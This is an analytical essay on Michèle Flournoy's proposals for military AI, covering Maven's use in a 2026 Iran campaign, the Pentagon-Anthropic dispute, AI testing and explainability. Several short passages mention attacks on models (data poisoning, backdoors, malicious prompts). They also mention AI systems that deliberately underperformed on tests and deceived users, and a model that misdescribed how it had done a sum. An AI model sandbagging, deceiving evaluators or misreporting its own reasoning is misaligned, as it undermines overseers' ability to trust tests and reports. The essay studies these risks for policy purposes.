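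American forces used Maven, which included Anthropic's model Claude, when they attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The system suggested hundreds of targets and gave their coordinates, according to The Decoder. It also recommended weapons and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. The military hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

This is the faster decision-making that Flournoy predicted, but the number of targets doesn't show how many were correct. On the same day, a strike on a primary school in Minab killed more than 170 people, most of them students. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, notes that American officials told the New York Times an investigation had found the United States responsible. That finding doesn't show whether software had any part in choosing the target.

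The Pentagon has continued to favor Palantir. In August 2026 Feinberg told officials to spend up to $243.9 million on its services by the end of March 2027, without saying which products or whose budget, according to Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo*. Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*, pointed out that the order doesn't give the justification that the rules require for work without competition. In 2019 Flournoy asked for leaders who would push the military services from the top, but she also wanted companies to compete, and here the Pentagon gained speed largely by skipping competition. Adoption has sped up mainly through orders from above, a war and one big contractor, and much less through her reforms.

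Maven now belongs to the office for which Flournoy wanted more money in 2023. The Pentagon renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, after Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's programs continue as before, but that its website now names only two leaders and spokespersons would not say who runs Maven. An anonymous source said that Maven's director had left the post and that several senior jobs were empty. Even with more money, an office in that state would probably struggle to manage the reforms Flournoy wanted from it.

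### Who sets the terms of use: the Anthropic dispute

A military that relies on commercial AI has to agree on terms with the companies that make it. The Pentagon and Anthropic failed to do so, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on the 26th.

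The administration then ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hours later, US Central Command used Claude in the attack on Iran, according to The Soufan Center (2026). On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days.

The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, and the appeals court agreed, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026). Commanders have reason to worry about software whose maker may object to the mission. The government also has a democratic argument, since voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. But a customer who dislikes a seller's terms can normally buy elsewhere. The Pentagon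 went further and also barred contractors from using Claude in their work on its systems.

The courts have split, partly because the Pentagon used two different laws. Prior (2026) reports in *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban, Clearing Path For Palantir* that in August a federal judge in California permanently blocked one designation as illegal and baseless. According to the law firm's account, the judge also found it to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, with the majority finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk.

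Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the September ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth had not provided the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The September ruling still stood when Morse gave this view on 20 November.

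Flournoy's main texts predate the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, so they don't show which side she would take. In her essay the Pentagon imposes safeguards on its vendors, but Anthropic, a vendor, tried to impose limits on the Pentagon. She did expect companies to care how the military used their products. In 2019 she told the task force that AI principles drafted by outside advisers would be a good basis for telling technology firms what the Pentagon "will do and won't do", which she thought would clear up misconceptions among their staff. But the Pentagon can rewrite its own principles, while changing the contractual limits Anthropic wanted would require both sides to agree.

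Her proposal for common standards and interfaces might have made the quarrel less damaging. *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (The News, 2026) cites a Washington Post report from March that Claude could be hard for the Pentagon to give up. If officials could replace one model with another in a few weeks, they would have less reason to fear a supplier's conditions or to punish the supplier for setting them. But that works only while some capable company will accept the Pentagon's terms. If every leading developer insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have to accept those limits, do without the best models, or force a company to supply one.

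## What she means by responsible AI: testing, trust and limits on use

Flournoy wants the Pentagon to decide what it will and won't use AI for, say so in public, and test its systems well enough to show that they stay within those limits. She presents this as a condition of moving fast. In the 2023 essay, she predicts that the first time AI causes a very bad decision on the battlefield, troops will probably stop trusting it and lawmakers will probably suspend or ban it. Testing catches some of those failures beforehand, so a military that tests carefully may field its first systems later but keep them in service longer.

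### Whether failures stop adoption

The Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Scharre writes in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) that people were "in the loop" both times, but automation was part of why they didn't understand what the system was doing. After the second incident, the military effectively took the Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion. Flournoy's argument would lead one to expect this reaction, but the Army went back to using the Patriot, and many other countries have bought it.

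Her prediction also depends on people learning of a failure, tracing it to AI and being willing to act. In the war with Iran, nobody has shown publicly whether software played a part in the strike on the Minab school. The campaign lasted 38 days, and on 1 May the Pentagon raised from one to eight the number of companies cleared to supply frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) to its most secret networks, according to Kane and Chaudhry. If AI did contribute to the school strike, the suspension Flournoy expects didn't follow.

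Secrecy weakens the argument further. The Stimson Center warned that new Pentagon regulations would probably keep Congress from getting the operational test data it needs, and lawmakers can't suspend a system over failures they never hear about. A defense secretary who expects to keep errors secret could even conclude from Flournoy's argument that secrecy is easier than testing. A simpler reason to test is that a system that picks the wrong targets kills the wrong people and wastes missiles, whether or not anyone finds out. Flournoy mentions such deaths too, but her argument that testing helps the Pentagon move faster depends on the public reaction to them.

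Failures are harder to hide from the troops who use a system. Kane and Chaudhry argue that if nobody has mapped how a model fails, operators learn to distrust it and work around it. They also warn that operators may defer too much to a model that writes fluently and supplies precise coordinates. In 2005 a Defense Science Board inquiry into the Patriot missile system found that the Army had trained its crews to trust the software, so more trust would not have helped them. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for testers, uses the term "calibrated trust" for trust that matches how well a system performs. That seems a better aim than Flournoy's, since she writes mostly as if the Pentagon's problem were too little trust.

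### Why ordinary tests fail

Programmers write the rules of ordinary software, so testers can check each rule. A machine-learning model derives its rules from examples, and often nobody can read them. Smith, Martinez and colleagues, at Sandia National Laboratories, call these models black boxes and say that evaluating their weaknesses is a gap in current testing practice. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) adds that testers must track versions of very large data sets and repeat old tests when the data change, because retraining that fixes one error can introduce another.

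In *Building Trust Through Testing*, Flournoy, Haines and Chefitz named brittleness, scarce data and integration into complex systems among the main difficulties, according to CSET. A brittle model tends to fail when conditions differ from those in its training data.

An invented example shows how much damage brittleness can do. Suppose a model labels vehicles as military or civilian and is right 98 percent of the time on both kinds. It scans 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 are military:

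| | Familiar terrain | New terrain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on military vehicles | 98% | 98% |
| Accuracy on civilian vehicles | 98% | 90% |
| Military vehicles flagged | 49 | 49 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 199 | 995 |
| Share of flagged vehicles that are military | about 20% | about 5% |

Even in familiar terrain, four out of five flagged vehicles are civilian, because civilian vehicles are so much more common. A test with equal numbers of each would not show this, since 98 percent of the flagged vehicles would be military. In new terrain, the model's accuracy on civilian vehicles falls by only eight percentage points, but false alarms rise fivefold. An analyst used to finding one real target in every five flags would now find one in about 21.

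This is hard to prevent because data are scarce. An enemy has good reason to hide its newest vehicles until a war starts, so developers may have few pictures of them for training or testing. Combining programs adds another problem. If a second program ranks the flagged vehicles for attack, its developers may have tested it only on lists with few mistakes, and neither team would have seen how the two programs behave together.

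A National Academies committee that studied AI testing for the Air Force treated "how much testing is enough" as the fundamental question. Statistics gives a partial answer. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure. The trials must also resemble the conditions of real use, and testers can no longer rely on the old count after a major retraining. Simulation can supply thousands of trials cheaply, but the results are only as reliable as the simulation's match to the battlefield.

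### What the 2020 report proposed

In CSET's summary of the report, Flournoy and her co-authors asked the Pentagon to pay for research on testing with companies and universities, and to scale its tests to the risk of each use. Flournoy said at the event that no single method would suit every system, according to CSET's *Former national security leaders want DOD to work more collaboratively*. This makes sense. A model that predicts when a truck needs new brakes can go into service after a modest trial, because a mechanic will notice most of its mistakes. The vehicle model above would need much more testing, and more still if its output went straight to a weapon.

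They also proposed a team under the Deputy Secretary of Defense, with members from the armed services and several Pentagon offices. It would mostly coordinate research on testing but would also assess particular models. This could stop each service from inventing its own methods. The risk is that the deputy secretary is often the official pushing hardest for faster adoption, as Feinberg has been with Maven. A team that reports to the deputy could help engineers test well, but it would be a poor replacement for the independent testing office that Congress created in 1983.

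They suggested that Congress give the Pentagon new budget authority to buy test tools and studies from private companies. Chefitz wanted the Pentagon to copy private practice on simulation and on standards for safety-critical systems, and to learn from accidents with self-driving cars. Self-driving cars are a useful but limited comparison, because military systems also face adversaries who are trying to make them fail.

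Flournoy proposed red-teaming, in which testers attack a system as an enemy would. At CSET's event, she said that "the adversary gets a vote" and will try to poison the data or make the system malfunction. A red team might paint patterns on a civilian truck until the model labels it a tank, or slip mislabeled pictures into the training data. Language models have since given attackers more options. Scharre describes malicious prompts, hidden backdoors, and false information left where a model will read it, "like cognitive land mines". Even if a red team finds no attack that works, one may still exist.

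Jane Pinelis, who ran testing at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said at the event that some people at the Pentagon feared more testing would become a "bottleneck". Flournoy shared the worry, and said the Pentagon could lose its technical edge if it didn't balance thorough testing against speed. But Scharre thinks slow purchasing, bureaucracy and military culture hold adoption back far more than safety policy does. If he is right, loosening the tests would save less time than critics of testing expect.

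### "Fully understood"

In the essay, Flournoy asks the Pentagon to ensure that any model it adopts is explainable, which she defines as "fully understood by its users and developers". No large language model meets this standard. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model's internal computations produce its answers, have made progress, but only on small pieces of behavior. In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how one of their models added 36 and 59. It estimated the approximate sum along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the method taught in school, carrying the one. The researchers said their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Methods have improved since then, but no developer seems close to a full account of a frontier model.

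Taken literally, her standard would rule out the language models the Pentagon now uses for targeting. She probably didn't intend that, because she adds that the Pentagon should meet the standard "without stifling innovation" and mainly through stronger testing. But a test shows what a system does under certain conditions and gives little evidence of why the system does it.

Explanations can also mislead the people who use them. In a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people who saw an AI system's explanations were more likely to accept its advice, whether or not the advice was right. The National Academies use a more modest notion, "justified confidence". For the vehicle model, this could mean that an operator knows which terrain the testers covered, how many false alarms to expect there, and when to stop using the model, without knowing how it works inside.

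Her demand is more justified for frontier models. Scharre notes that, in experiments, AI systems have deliberately underperformed on tests and deceived users. If a model can behave differently when it detects a test, good results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in use, and examining its internal workings becomes more valuable. Flournoy is right to want the Pentagon to fund this research, but she makes the success of this research a condition of buying anything.

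### A model of Xi Jinping

Flournoy's proposed language model of Xi Jinping would be very hard to test, because Xi has never ordered an attack on Taiwan. Suppose one model puts the chance of an attack at 1 percent a year and another at 10 percent, a difference that would justify very different defense budgets. After ten years without an attack, the evidence would favor the first model by only about 2.6 to 1.

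Analysts could test the model on smaller decisions, such as China's decision to hold large exercises around Taiwan after Nancy Pelosi's visit in August 2022. They would have to train it only on texts from before the decision, because later ones describe what happened. Even a good score on exercises would be weak evidence that the model could predict decisions about war, where the stakes for Xi are far higher.

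Flournoy's condition that the model invent nothing would be hard to meet. Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark on which frontier models made things up on roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. Newer models may well do better, but a model could quote every speech correctly and still be wrong about what Xi will do.

China's government also writes many of the texts that the model would be trained on. If Beijing suspected that Washington relied on such a model, it could word speeches to mislead the model, which is the data poisoning Flournoy warned about in 2020. Scharre worries that AI could feed analysts information that confirms what they already believe about an enemy. The model would be safest as a research tool that finds relevant passages and sets out the case for several different predictions, which analysts could check. They should give very little weight to its estimate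 of the probability of war.

### Her account of the Pentagon's rules

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Flournoy summarizes them fairly but makes the traceability principle stricter than it is. She writes that all AI must be made and used in ways people can understand and explain, while the principle requires only that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding" of the technology, with auditable methods and data sources. The Pentagon could meet the actual standard today. She also leaves out the part that matters most after a bad strike, a clause under which Pentagon personnel remain responsible for the AI they develop and use.

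On autonomous weapons, she writes that Pentagon leaders have told commanders and operators to use "careful judgment". The directive in force when she wrote, Directive 3000.09 of January 2023, called for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That wording doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and the directive relied instead on testing and senior review. Three top officials, including the Under Secretary for Policy (Flournoy's old post), had to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Human-supervised weapons that defend bases or ships against sudden attacks were exempt, and the deputy secretary could waive the review for urgent military need. Flournoy mentions neither the review nor the exceptions, although the review was probably the strongest check in the directive.

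Flournoy writes that the Pentagon has "forbidden the use of AI in its nuclear command-and-control systems", which is wrong, or at least much too broad. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This allows AI to help people with those actions. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would improve nuclear command and control but must never make the decisions.

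Flournoy's example of Rhombus Power's missile-warning software is hard to reconcile with a ban on AI in nuclear command and control. The software may not formally belong to the command-and-control system, but warning is one of that system's functions. A false warning could also push a president towards a terrible decision, so requiring a human to decide leaves much of the risk to be addressed through testing. Nuclear crises, like attacks on Taiwan, offer very few real cases to test against.

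### Pentagon testing since 2024

The Pentagon's written advice on testing AI has improved and is closer to what Flournoy asked for in 2020. Its February 2025 guidebook advises testers to work with developers from early on and to examine unexpected behavior, human-machine teaming and compliance with responsible AI policies. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) followed in September and covers systems that act with little or no human involvement. A CNAS (2025) report by Josh Wallin also called for faster, repeated rounds of testing. But the guidebooks don't provide the staff to do the testing, and Shanahan told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Pentagon "is not well postured yet" to test AI, although he thought nobody in the world was better at testing than the American armed services.

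In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the independent test office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. He said the office duplicated work done elsewhere and the cut would save more than $300 million a year. Amy Henninger, nominated to lead the office, told senators in July that she would press for "automation everywhere", but not at the expense of live testing, according to Defense One's *More automation—that's what the pick to lead Pentagon weapons testing wants* (2025). Automation should let a small staff rerun thousands of software tests after each update, but it can't do much to replace experts who question whether the tests were realistic.

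The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, judged in its January 2026 AI strategy that moving too slowly was riskier than fielding imperfectly aligned AI (Department of War, 2026). Flournoy had called both dangers unacceptable. The strategy created a board that can waive any testing rule not set by law, and it required the Pentagon to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of their release. Hegseth said the Pentagon would now treat barriers in testing as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Flournoy also thought the old testing system was poorly suited to AI, but she wanted to replace it before the Pentagon relied on the new AI systems. The ethical principles and the weapons directive are Pentagon policy rather than law, so the board appears able to waive the tests they call for.

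Completing the 3,000 clean trials from the earlier calculation in thirty days would mean running 100 a day for a single use of a single model, with no time to fix anything that went wrong. Testers could manage that for a tool that summarizes documents, but hardly for one that recommends targets.

In June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* on AI in national security. It requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says that in practice agencies should test a system before deployment, monitor it in use and be able to cut it off. Flournoy asked for much the same. But according to Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum drops its predecessor's requirement for several layers of review before deployment, while keeping the language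 on human accountability. Kane and Chaudhry add that the memorandum names no office to do the assurance work and directs no money to it.
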